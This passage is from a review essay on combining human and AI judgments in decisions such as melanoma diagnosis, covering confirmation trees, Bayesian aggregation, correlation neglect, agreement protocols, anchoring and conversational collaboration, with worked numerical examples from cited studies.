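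Feedback seems to matter most when people also get explanations of the AI's answers. When participants got explanations without feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they got both, the pair tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the credible interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. This difference may be why the 2024 review found no overall benefit from explanations. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and people need to see some outcomes before they can tell good explanations from bad ones.

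None of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment, so the comparison is between studies, and other differences among them could account for the result. Only 24 effect sizes come from conditions with both feedback and explanations. Berger and colleagues also examined three studies with data on individual cases and found that participants learned to follow a better AI over time only if the task offered informative signals.

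Even if feedback works, a clinic cannot supply it as an experiment can, because laboratory results come back only for moles that someone decided to biopsy. A dermatologist who overrules the AI and orders a biopsy learns within days whether that was right, but one who overrules it and sends the patient home may not find out for years, and a mistake in that case can be fatal.

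## Combining judgments made independently

People who see an AI's answer often keep their own when they should switch. A clinic can avoid this problem by having a dermatologist and an AI each judge a mole without seeing the other's answer, then using a fixed rule to turn the two judgments into a decision. Nobody has to evaluate advice, but the rule must settle disagreements.

### Using each party's confidence

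If both parties state how sure they are, Bayes' rule can combine their judgments. Suppose the mole is as likely to be malignant as harmless before anyone looks at it. The dermatologist then puts the chance of melanoma at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, and the AI puts it at 40%, or odds of 4 to 6. If the two judgments rest on independent evidence, the odds multiply to (7/3) × (4/6) = 14/9, a probability of about 61%. The clinic sides with the dermatologist, but with less confidence than the dermatologist had alone.

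The combined estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Two independent opinions of 70% would combine to 84%. But if both parties based their opinions only on the same ragged border, the second would add almost nothing, and the estimate should stay near 70%.

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) estimates how strongly the person's and the AI's judgments are correlated, rather than assuming they are independent. In its model, the person and the AI each have a hidden score for every possible label. The correct label tends to score higher, but the scores include noise that may be correlated between the two. People report only one label and whether their confidence is low, medium or high, so the model also estimates how those ratings relate to the hidden scores. It makes these estimates from cases with known answers, then computes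 the most probable label for new cases.

They tested it on 4,800 distorted photographs, which 145 people and five image classifiers sorted into 16 categories such as bear, boat and oven. The correlation between two people's scores was about 0.7, and between two classifiers' scores it was 0.65 to 0.75. Between a person and a classifier it was only about 0.4. To see what that is worth, define a party's skill as the typical gap between its scores for right and wrong labels, divided by the noise. For two equally skilled parties with correlation *ρ*, the paper's formula reduces to

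combined skill = individual skill × √(2/(1 + *ρ*)).

Adding a second person therefore raises skill by about 8%, while adding an equally skilled classifier raises it by about 20%. By the general version of the formula, a classifier with four fifths of a person's skill is about as useful a partner as another person. Likewise, a person with four fifths of a classifier's skill is about as useful a partner to it as a second classifier, but a person with less skill than that is less useful. Steyvers and colleagues accordingly found that mixed pairs beat both all-human and all-machine pairs only within a fairly narrow range, where people and classifiers had similar accuracy.

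Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replaced the Bayesian model with a simple logistic regression. Each party's answer becomes a number whose sign gives the choice and whose size gives the confidence. The regression learns a weight for each party and adds the weighted numbers. The regression takes seconds to run and was more accurate than the Bayesian model in their tests.

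One test used 100 summaries of neuroscience papers, each paired with a version in which GPT-4 had altered the findings. Human experts and three Llama 2 language models had to pick the real one. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, yet adding a human judgment improved every team of one, two or three models. When the researchers discarded the confidence ratings, the benefit of adding a human was no longer reliable. They had chosen models only a little better than people because a person could have nothing to contribute alongside a far better model. The experiment shows that adding a person can help when the gap in accuracy is small, but the gap may well be larger with a current model.

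### Using a second person

In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides the case. This settles disagreements without confidence ratings or training data. *Confirmation trees*, which introduced the idea in 2023, presents it as a way to improve accuracy while keeping people in control, since at least one person has always chosen the final answer.

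For yes-or-no questions, the outcome is the same as a majority vote among the two people and the AI. If the first person and the AI agree, they already have a majority, so the tree skips the second person's vote. If they disagree, the second person's vote creates a majority. With more than two possible answers, the two methods are no longer equivalent, because the second person may give a third answer.

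Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, derive its accuracy when everyone's errors are independent. If each person is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, the tree is right with probability

*pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*q*.

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where the AI is wrong but both people are right, and where the first person is wrong but the AI and the tie-breaker are right. With the dermatologist at 70% and the AI at 80%, as in the earlier example, the combined accuracy is 56% + 9.8% + 16.8% = 82.6%. The clinic consults 1.38 people per case on average, because 38% of cases need a tie-breaker. A majority vote among three such dermatologists would be right 78.4% of the time and use an average of 2.42 people per case, even if the third voted only when the first two disagreed.

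The tree overrules the AI only when two people have separately contradicted it, so the tree is more accurate than the AI exactly when two people who both contradict the AI are right more often than wrong. If the two people judge independently and are each right 70% of the time, the tree is more accurate as long as the AI's accuracy is below about 84%.

Real errors are not independent, so Berger and colleagues applied the tree to recorded judgments from six datasets. Two covered skin cancer, two covered geopolitical forecasting, and the others covered deepfake videos and criminal rearrest. The tree was more accurate than a three-person majority vote on all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It even beat majority votes of 15 people. But it did not achieve complementarity on any dataset, because the AI alone was always more accurate than the tree,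 even on the rearrest data, where the AI was only slightly better than a single person.

The tree may still suit organisations that cannot let an AI decide alone. European guidelines, for example, recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. A clinic can also adjust the tree's balance between missed cases and false alarms by changing how suspicious a mole must look before the AI's answer is yes. If the AI's answer is always yes, one person's yes is enough for a biopsy, and if it is always no, both people must say yes. These extremes are two-person versions of the lenient and strict biopsy rules, and other settings fall between them. In every dataset, the tree at some settings both found more true cases and raised fewer false alarms than the three-person vote.

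### Tie-breakers compared with people who take advice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with the usual alternative, using AI as an advisor, on 10 datasets with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, classifying lesions in colonoscopy videos, and spotting false headlines and fake hotel reviews. The tree was more accurate in every dataset, with an overall gain of 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). Gains in individual datasets ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points, and the interval included zero in four of the ten.

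Some of this gain comes from extra labour, because the tree needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases and the comparison does not hold the number of people constant. The researchers also simulated the tree by pairing the recorded judgments of people who had worked without AI. In a real clinic, a tie-breaker would know that the case was disputed, which might make them more careful or less confident.

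The arrangements differ in how they settle disagreements, which made up about a third of cases. When the AI was right and the person was wrong, people taking advice switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time, whereas independent tie-breakers sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person was right, people taking advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time, whereas tie-breakers supported that answer only 47% of the time. The tree is worse at catching the AI's mistakes, but it did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

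Berger and colleagues explain the advice-takers' results with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell a signal from noise from how readily they report a signal. Here the signal is correct advice. The hit rate is the share of correct opposing advice that people adopt, and the false alarm rate is the share of incorrect opposing advice that they adopt. Two quantities follow:

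*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. A *d*′ of zero means people cannot tell good advice from bad, and a positive *c* means they are reluctant to take either kind. At the pooled rates of 34% and 20%, *d*′ is about 0.43 and *c* is about 0.63, so people are poor at telling good advice from bad and tend to resist both. The model used each dataset's accuracies, *d*′ and *c* to predict which arrangement would do better, and it was correct in 37 of 41 comparisons.

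With the 70% accurate dermatologist and the 80% accurate AI, advice-taking at these rates would be right in about 75% of cases. That total combines the 56% of cases where both are right, 80% of the 14% where only the dermatologist is right, and 34% of the 24% where only the AI is right. The tree's accuracy depends on which tie-breaker rates go into the calculation.

| Arrangement | Disagreements settled correctly | Overall accuracy |
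|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist with AI advice, at the pooled rates | 51% | 75.4% |
| Tree, at the measured tie-breaker rates | 62% | 79.6% |
| AI alone | 63% | 80% |
| Tree, with an independent tie-breaker | 70% | 82.6% |

This is only an illustration, because the rates are averages over datasets in which people and AI had other accuracies, and the calculation still treats the first dermatologist's errors as independent of the AI's. But it shows how shared errors can cancel the tree's advantage over the AI. An independent tie-breaker would be right 70% of the time, whether the first dermatologist or the AI was wrong. The measured tie-breakers did about that well when the first person was wrong and much worse when the AI was wrong, which suggests that people tend to err on the same cases as the AI. If errors were independent, two dermatologists who overruled the AI would be right 58% of the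 time. At the measured rates, they would be right slightly less than half the time, so the clinic would do better to keep the AI's answer.

The same figures show how much accuracy people lose by resisting advice. If the dermatologist discriminated no better than before but was as willing to switch as the odds justified, they would adopt 93% of correct opposing advice and 85% of incorrect opposing advice. Their accuracy would rise from 75.4% to 80.4%, only just better than the AI alone. To match the independent tie-breaker's 82.6% with no bias toward switching or keeping their own answer, the dermatologist would need a *d*′ of about 1.05, more than twice the pooled figure.

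Explaining the AI's advice did not generally close the gap. The tree was more accurate than people given explained advice in 11 of 16 conditions, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. All three were in a hotel review task in which unaided people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. A person breaking ties on that task does little better than chance, so people did better by following the AI. The tree needs people who are good at the task itself, even though they don't have to judge advice well.

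The choice of tie-breaker therefore matters. In the five studies where the same people worked with and without advice, Berger and colleagues sorted participants into low, middle and high performers. When the tie-breaker was a high performer, low performers gained 17 points over taking AI advice, and even high performers gained 5.6. When the tie-breaker was a low performer, all three groups did slightly worse than with advice. A clinic should therefore have its junior doctors judge first and keep its senior dermatologists for the disputed cases. Berger and colleagues also suggest that judging without the AI may help doctors keep their skills, though they did not test this.

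### Diagnoses with thousands of possible answers

A patient with chest pain might have any of hundreds of conditions, so a doctor usually gives a ranked list of possibilities, known as a differential diagnosis. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined such lists from physicians and language models. They used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 physician diagnoses from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on cases and then see the correct answer. Five language models each gave their five most probable diagnoses for the same cases.

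Before counting votes, the researchers had to work out which answers meant the same thing. They standardised spelling, plurals and abbreviations, then looked up each answer in SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary that gives each condition a code and lists its synonyms. This matched 84% of the physicians' answers and 78% of the models'. For the rest, a language-processing model represented each phrase as a list of numbers and chose the SNOMED CT entry with the most similar numbers. When the researchers tested this second method on the answers they had already matched, it gave the same code 99.4% of the time.

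Each diagnosis then received a score from every physician and model that listed it, equal to the weight of that physician or model divided by the diagnosis's rank on the list. These scores were added together. Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists a blood clot in the lung first and pneumonia second. A model with a weight of 1.5 lists pneumonia first, heart failure second and the clot third. Pneumonia scores 1/2 + 1.5 = 2 and the clot scores 1 + 1.5/3 = 1.5, so pneumonia leads. If a second physician, also with a weight of 1, lists the clot first and leaves out pneumonia, the clot's score rises to 2.5 and it overtakes pneumonia.

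The researchers learned the weights from a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. Each correct answer raised a party's weight, and raised it more when the rest of the group had been wrong. Because many physicians had diagnosed only a few cases, all physicians shared one weight, while each model had its own.

Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, but adding a single physician's list of diagnoses improved the accuracy of every model and of all five combined. The models' lists omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. A single physician named the missing diagnosis in 30% to 38% of those cases, most often in first place, and a group of five physicians named it in 55% to 65%.

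Wrong answers also do less damage in this setting because two parties can be wrong in thousands of different ways, whereas on a yes-or-no question two parties who are both wrong necessarily agree. When a physician and a model both ranked a wrong diagnosis first, they seldom chose the same one, while two models made the same mistake more often. Wrong diagnoses are therefore spread across the combined list, while correct ones accumulate votes. This may be why physicians improved even models that were better than they were, whereas the tree's human votes did not.

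The cases were written exercises, chosen partly for their educational value, and probably include fewer routine illnesses than a real clinic sees, so Zöller and colleagues regard the gains as an upper bound. The models were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and newer ones leave less for physicians to add. In this study, the most accurate of the five models already gained the least from human help. It omitted the right diagnosis in about a third of cases, and one physician could supply it in roughly 10% to 13% of all cases. If a newer model omitted it in only 10% of cases and physicians still named it in a third of those, they could add it in at most about 3% of all cases. Even that may be optimistic, because the cases a better model still misses are likely to be hard for physicians too.

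### Forecasts

Forecasting offers tests with somewhat newer models, on questions that nobody could have looked up in advance. The simplest method is to average the probabilities. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) sets out the classical result for this, which under squared error reads

error of the average = average error of the members − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance between the members' forecasts and their mean. If a person gives 50% to an event, an AI gives 90%, and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01. Averaging gives 70%, with an error of 0.09, which equals the average error of 0.13 minus a diversity of 0.04. The average beats the typical member but not the AI. To beat the better of two forecasters over a set of questions, diversity has to exceed half the gap between their errors. As one of them pulls ahead, that becomes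 harder.

The gap was large in an experiment by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*. They asked people and language models to predict which of 30 technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise more. They scored each predicted ranking by its correlation with the final one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The best of three trained investors scored 0.45 and the combined ranking of 346 managers scored 0.19, while Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74. Averaging the best investor's predictions with Gemini's gave 0.67, and no combination that included people did better than Gemini alone.

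Equal weighting is only part of the explanation. The investors' rankings correlated with those of the best models at between about 0.2 and 0.58. If two rankings that score 0.45 and 0.74 correlate at about 0.58, averaging them yields roughly 0.67. At that correlation, even ideal weights would leave the combination at about 0.74, because the investor's ranking contained almost nothing useful that Gemini's lacked. With only 30 projects, this could partly be chance.

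The result also depends on how forecasts are scored. The managers' top five picks raised 85% as much money as the five most successful projects. That was close to the best models' result and far above the best investor's 50%. The managers were poor at ranking mediocre projects but good at recognising the big successes, so an investor who can back only five projects might value the managers' judgment more than the correlation of 0.19 suggests.

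*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favorable result, obtained by using much stronger human forecasts. The system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, runs several AI agents that search the news and make separate forecasts. A supervising agent investigates their disagreements, and a statistical correction then offsets the models' tendency to stay too close to 50%. On the benchmark ForecastBench, the system matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, where traders bet on events and the price serves as a joint forecast, it was slightly less accurate than the market. Combining its forecasts with the market's prices was more accurate than using either alone.

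A market price pools the judgments of many people with money at stake, some of whom may use AI, so this is not evidence that an ordinary forecaster would add anything. Berger and colleagues applied the confirmation tree to two forecasting datasets in which the human forecasters were members of the public recruited online. The tree beat a vote among three people but not the AI alone. In these forecasting tests, as in the seven clinical studies of AI as advisor, combinations beat both the humans and the AI only where the humans were slightly better than the AI. In the open-ended diagnoses, however, adding physicians' judgments improved results even when the model was more accurate than the physicians.

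A weaker forecaster whose errors are uncorrelated with the others' can add more to a combination than a stronger one that duplicates them, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026). That forecaster can be another AI model. Leading language models tend to make highly correlated forecasts, according to *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, but some are less correlated than others. On questions from a 2025 tournament, Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, yet it was the hardest to replace in the best combination because its forecasts differed most from the others'. In the Kickstarter experiment, the best addition to Gemini was also another model, GPT-5 Mini. Adding it raised the correlation from 0.74 to 0.77, but Csaszar and colleagues could not distinguish this gain from chance.

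## Exchanging judgments before deciding

When a dermatologist and an AI assess a mole separately, neither learns from the other. If they exchange judgments first, both can revise them, but they may also count the same evidence twice.

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having melanoma. A dermatologist runs a test whose result is four times as likely with melanoma as without it, which raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI has the same test result and one finding against melanoma that halves the odds, so it reports 2 to 1, or 67%. Because the AI has all the dermatologist's evidence, the right joint answer is 67%. But a dermatologist who treats the AI as an independent source multiplies the two odds and gets 8 to 1, or 89%. The dermatologist's estimate therefore rises from 80% to 89%, even though the AI's only new information was evidence against melanoma.

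People often give AI advice too little weight, which makes this mistake smaller but doesn't remove it. If the dermatologist counts the AI's report at half strength, the odds become 4 × √2, or about 5.7 to 1 (85%), which is still a move in the wrong direction. To get the right answer, the dermatologist has to know what the AI based its 67% on.

### When the AI knows what the person knows

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* works out when this mistake, correlation neglect, outweighs the benefit of hearing the AI. It starts from an identity that holds for squared error and several other measures of loss:

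gain from AI assistance = marginal value of the AI's information − behavioural penalty.

The marginal value of an AI's report is how much a person's loss would fall if they made the best use of the report combined with what they already knew. The penalty is the extra loss from using the report less well than that. Under squared error, the penalty equals the average squared difference between the person's answer and the best answer available from both sources. When the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the person does better without the AI.

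To say when that happens, the paper adds a simple picture of what each party knows. There is a large pool of equally informative clues about some quantity, such as the depth of a tumour. The person averages the clues they have, and the AI averages the clues it has. Information overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already holds. A person who neglects correlation knows how accurate each average is but treats the two as independent. Their expected squared error is then

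1/*T* + 2*λa*/*T*², where *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*.

Here *p*, *h* and *a* are the precisions (one divided by the variance) of the prior knowledge, the person's clues and the AI's clues. The person alone has an error of 1/(*p* + *h*), and the AI alone 1/(*p* + *a*).

For example, let the dermatologist have 12 clues, let the prior knowledge be worth another 12, and let two thirds of the AI's clues be ones that the dermatologist already has. On a scale where guessing without any clues gives an error of 1, the formulas give these errors:

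| AI's clues (shared ones) | Dermatologist alone | AI alone | Dermatologist with AI, double counting | Dermatologist with AI, best possible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (4) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 12 (8) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 18 (12) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

When the AI has 6 clues, its estimate has a marginal value of about 0.017, but double counting subtracts 0.024, so the dermatologist would do better not to see it. With 12 clues, the marginal value rises to 0.045 and the penalty only to 0.027, and the combined judgment is better than either party's alone. With 18 clues, the AI has all the dermatologist's information, and a dermatologist who double counts only makes the AI's answer worse.

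How the best arrangement changes as the AI improves depends on the overlap:

- Below one half, the AI adds more new clues than repeated ones. Even a weak AI helps, and the combination beats both parties until the AI becomes strong enough to do better alone.
- At intermediate overlap, as in the table, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, a stronger one produces complementarity, and a still stronger one does better alone.
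- At high overlap, the combination never beats both parties. The person should decide alone until the AI is more accurate, and then the AI should.

The boundary between intermediate and high overlap is ½ + *h*/(2(*p* + *h*)), which is 0.75 in the example. It approaches 1 as the person's own evidence outweighs the prior knowledge. The paper also argues that overlap stays roughly constant as models improve, because a better model draws more clues from the same pool. Overlap could change if a new kind of sensor were introduced or if doctors started paying attention to different things.

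In all three patterns the AI alone eventually does best, and the paper concludes that automation is inevitable. That conclusion assumes that AI improves while people keep misusing it in the same way. For someone who used the AI's report as well as possible, deciding together would never be worse than leaving the decision to the AI. The two tie at 0.40 in the last row of the table because the AI already has every clue the dermatologist has. Whether the AI alone does best therefore depends on how people behave as well as on how capable AI becomes.

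The paper does not measure overlap in real clinics. It also assumes that people give the AI's estimate as much weight as its accuracy would justify if the estimate were independent. Real users tend to resist AI advice, so the thresholds could be quite different for them. Independent evidence supports correlation neglect itself, including a study of radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues that the paper cites.

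The paper's recommendations don't depend on the exact thresholds. Developers could train AI systems to predict what people miss, and interfaces could separate new information from what the user already has. In the opening example, the AI could report "one finding against melanoma, which halves the odds" instead of 67%. The dermatologist would then correctly lower the odds from 4:1 to 2:1.

### Talking until the answers agree

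Another remedy is to keep exchanging estimates. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two perfectly rational people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current estimates are common knowledge (both know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on), then the estimates must be equal. Later work showed that such people can reach equal estimates by taking turns stating their current ones, without describing their evidence.

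Suppose a drug is dangerous only for patients who carry a certain gene variant and also take a certain other medicine. The AI knows whether the patient carries the variant, and the dermatologist knows whether they take the medicine. Each fact has a 50% chance of being true, independently of the other, and for this patient both are true. The AI speaks first and estimates a 50% chance that the drug is dangerous. It would have said 0% if the patient didn't carry the variant, so the dermatologist can infer from this estimate alone that the patient carries it, and answers 100%.

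If the two had instead written down their first opinions at the same time, both would have written 50%. Because they appeared to agree, they might have stopped there. The matching numbers help only if each works out what the other must know to say 50%.

Real clinicians aren't perfectly rational, and neither are AI systems. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace perfect rationality with a condition that an ordinary learning algorithm can meet. Their procedure repeats the following steps over many cases:

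1. The AI and the person each see their own information about the case.
2. The AI states a probability.
3. The person replies with a probability of their own.
4. They continue to take turns, revising as they like, until two consecutive statements differ by no more than a chosen margin *ε*.
5. Both learn the true outcome, and the next case begins.

The condition is called conversation calibration. If the AI is conversation calibrated, then among all the cases in which the dermatologist said 70% and the AI then answered 40% in the same round of the conversation, 40% of the patients have melanoma. The same holds for every other pair of numbers. The dermatologist has to meet the matching condition when replying to the AI.

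In the cases just described, the AI's 40% has a lower average squared error than the dermatologist's 70%, and the difference is exactly (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09. Each round in which the parties still differ by more than *ε* therefore removes more than *ε*² of squared error. The error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so these disagreements can't continue indefinitely. Over enough cases, the parties agree within *ε* in all but a share *δ* of them after at most 1/(*ε*²*δ*) rounds. Their final answers are also more accurate on average than either party's first answers.

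That amounts to a guarantee of complementarity. Peng and colleagues' theorem rules out such a guarantee for parties who are calibrated separately, but conversation calibration takes account of what the other party has just said. In the example of eighteen patients, every patient to whom the dermatologist gave 25% and the AI gave 67% had melanoma, so a conversation-calibrated AI that heard 25% would have answered 100% for those patients.

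Under the theorem's bound, agreement within 10 percentage points in 90% of cases could take up to 1/(0.01 × 0.1) = 1,000 rounds. This is a worst case, in which almost every round brings only a small improvement, but the theorem doesn't guarantee agreement in few enough rounds for a busy clinic.

In a version better suited to clinics, the parties exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities. The dermatologist recommends a biopsy, the AI recommends a new photograph in six weeks, and they continue until each considers the other's choice within *ε* of the best one. The bound on the number of rounds falls to 1/(*εδ*), or 100 for the same margins, and it doesn't grow with the number of possible diagnoses.

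Collina and colleagues show how to convert any predictive model into one that is conversation calibrated, whoever it talks to. They only assume that the person meets this condition. The dermatologist who hears 67% and replies 89% does not meet it, because only 67% of such patients have melanoma. People might learn to do better from the outcomes in step 5, but a clinic rarely gets such complete feedback.

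### Agreeing without sharing what they know

A conversation can meet every condition and still end in a useless agreement. Suppose a transfusion is dangerous if the patient's blood group differs from the donor's. A doctor knows the patient's group, an AI knows the donor's, and each group is A or B with equal probability. Both say that the chance of a mismatch is 50%. Each would have said 50% whichever group they had seen, so neither learns anything about the other's information. They agree from the first round and would never change their estimates by repeating them, although they could settle the question by telling each other the blood groups.

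Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, give an abstract version of this case, in which the question is whether two random bits differ. They also give a condition that rules it out. Two pieces of information are substitutes if learning one is less useful to somebody who already has the other. If this remains true however far the conversation has narrowed down what each party might know, rational parties who nearly agree also hold beliefs close to those they would hold after sharing all their evidence. The blood groups are complements, because neither is useful without the other and the two together determine the answer.

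The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The two facts about the drug are also complements. Under squared error, learning that the patient carries the variant is worth twice as much to someone who already knows about the medicine. The exchange still worked because the AI's number depended on the underlying fact.

Complementary information can be very valuable in medicine. In an example from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a disease affects 0.1% of people, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases while wrongly flagging 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If the doctor and the AI independently flag the same person, the chance rises to 83%.

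*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which learning algorithms that are not perfectly rational can settle on an answer as good as the best formula using both parties' information. Whenever such a joint formula can beat a constant guess, at least one party must be able to beat that guess slightly using only its own information. For example, if a joint formula could improve on 30% across all the cases where the parties settled on 30%, one party could improve on it alone. The paper requires each party to make any improvement that its own information allows, so no joint formula can beat an answer that neither party can improve.

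Weighted sums of the two parties' information meet the condition, so two perfectly rational parties who reach agreement are at least as accurate as the best weighted sum of all the information they hold between them. This guarantee holds in the blood-group case but doesn't help, because no weighted sum of the two groups predicts a mismatch better than always guessing 50%. When an answer depends on how two facts combine, people and AI may have to exchange the facts themselves.

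Two estimates can also count as agreeing when the difference between them matters. Frongillo and colleagues point out that probabilities of one in a hundred and one in ten billion are close under squared error, though they are very far apart when the event is a catastrophe. Likewise, a dermatologist who says 1% and an AI that says 9% agree within 10 points, but 1% might justify sending the patient home and 9% might justify a biopsy. The paper extends its results to measures of error that treat such gaps as large.

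### Who speaks first

Most experiments allow only one exchange, so the main choice is whether people judge a case before or after they see the AI's answer. People who see the answer first may anchor on it, meaning they start from it and adjust too little. Judging the case first might prevent this.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 150 people in Spain judged three defendants from witness statements. A supposed AI system also assessed each defendant, and in the third case its assessment contradicted the statements. In that case, 66.2% of the participants who judged before seeing the wrong assessment gave the right verdict, compared with only 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it.

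But committing to a verdict first gave people little protection once they saw the wrong assessment. When the first group saw it and could confirm or change their verdict, only 43.2% gave the right one, against 34.2% of the other group at the same step, a difference that could easily be chance. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had the same result. After seeing the wrong assessments, about 30% of each group judged all three affected cases correctly.

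The wrong advice mostly made people hedge. In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 adopted the AI's verdict. Judging from the counts, another 67 chose "medium probability of guilt", although the statements clearly pointed one way. A measure of how often people accept wrong advice would not include these errors.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on diagnoses. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis of a written case before giving their own. The others worked out their answers first, then pasted them into the system with the case. The system could then produce a table showing where the two agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of each diagnosis, and the physicians could discuss it freely. Two physicians graded the answers without knowing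 where they came from.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The two orders did not differ reliably overall (3 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. We would expect them to score lower if anchoring on the AI were the main danger, but anchoring usually helps when the AI is this much better than the physicians.

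The AI also anchored on the physicians' answers. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI had gone first and in 48% when it had seen the physician's answers. The researchers had told the model to disregard those answers, but it did not always do so. Who answers first can therefore change how much information the two opinions share. A physician who treats a second opinion from an AI that has seen their answers as independent confirmation is partly counting their own opinion twice. A clinic could avoid this by withholding the physician's answers from the AI until it has replied.

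Research on matching faces, as a border guard does with a passport, is consistent with the trial's overall scores. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, summarise early studies in which people judged before they saw the AI's answer. Judging first changed how much people relied on the AI and how confident they were, but did not significantly change their overall accuracy. A likely reason is that people who have already committed to an answer resist both right and wrong advice. If so, judging first would help most when the AI is often wrong.

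### Open conversation

A conversation lets people supply missing facts, ask for the reasoning and challenge a step that looks wrong, rather than only accept or reject an answer. In the diagnosis trial, one physician told the AI that the case did not describe a fever, and the AI conceded that 99.6 °F (37.6 °C) did not count as one.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) measured what such conversations add, using 11,008 answers from ChatBench, a public dataset in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine more while chatting with one of two language models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

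Working alone, people answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty and people's abilities, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that chatting with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and chatting with Llama raised it by 16. Both models produced complementarity, meaning that people and the model together did better than either did alone. GPT-4o alone scored 32 points higher than Llama alone, but people working with GPT-4o scored about six points higher than people working with Llama.

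People improved with Llama's help even though it was less accurate than they were, so copying can't explain the gain. People also improved on questions that their model had failed to answer correctly alone. On questions that the person and the model would each probably have got wrong alone, the pair did 4.6 points better than it would have by always following whichever of them was more accurate on that question.

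Riedl and Weidmann attribute these gains to a skill that combines getting good answers from the AI, checking them for errors and knowing when to rely on them. People who worked well with the AI on questions it could solve also tended to work well with it on questions it couldn't. This skill correlated only moderately with the ability to answer questions alone: 0.34 in the full data and 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, which gives a better measure of solo ability.

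The most direct evidence is about how people elicited answers. Language models rated each person's messages for perspective-taking, meaning signs that the person considered what the AI knew and adapted to it, for instance by supplying a definition it had no way of knowing. People who did this more got better responses from the AI, and the same person got better responses on questions where they did it more than usual. People's ability when working alone did not predict the quality of the responses. Perspective-taking also predicted how well people did with the AI, but it did not clearly predict how well they did alone.

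This evidence is observational, and Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that a well-specified message may get a good response even if its writer wasn't considering the AI's point of view. The evidence on checking is less direct, since the researchers infer it mainly from gains on questions the AI couldn't solve alone. Some of those gains may also come from elicitation, because a model that fails a question in its standard wording may solve it after a person rephrases it. Checking was also imperfect, as people changed some right answers to wrong ones, and with GPT-4o most of the remaining harm occurred when the AI's advice was correct.

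For comparison, the researchers applied the same analysis to an older experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which 1,621 people received an AI's answer with an explanation but could not reply. On average, people with this advice also beat both the AI and people working alone. But nearly all the gain came from following the AI when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people working alone. Overall, people with advice achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain they would have made by choosing the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it.

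The contrast suggests that being able to reply helps people recover from the AI's mistakes, but it doesn't prove this. The two datasets differ in their questions, AI systems and participants, and nobody randomly assigned people to conversation or one-way advice. Multiple-choice questions are also easier to check than most real decisions, and newer models make fewer mistakes for people to correct.

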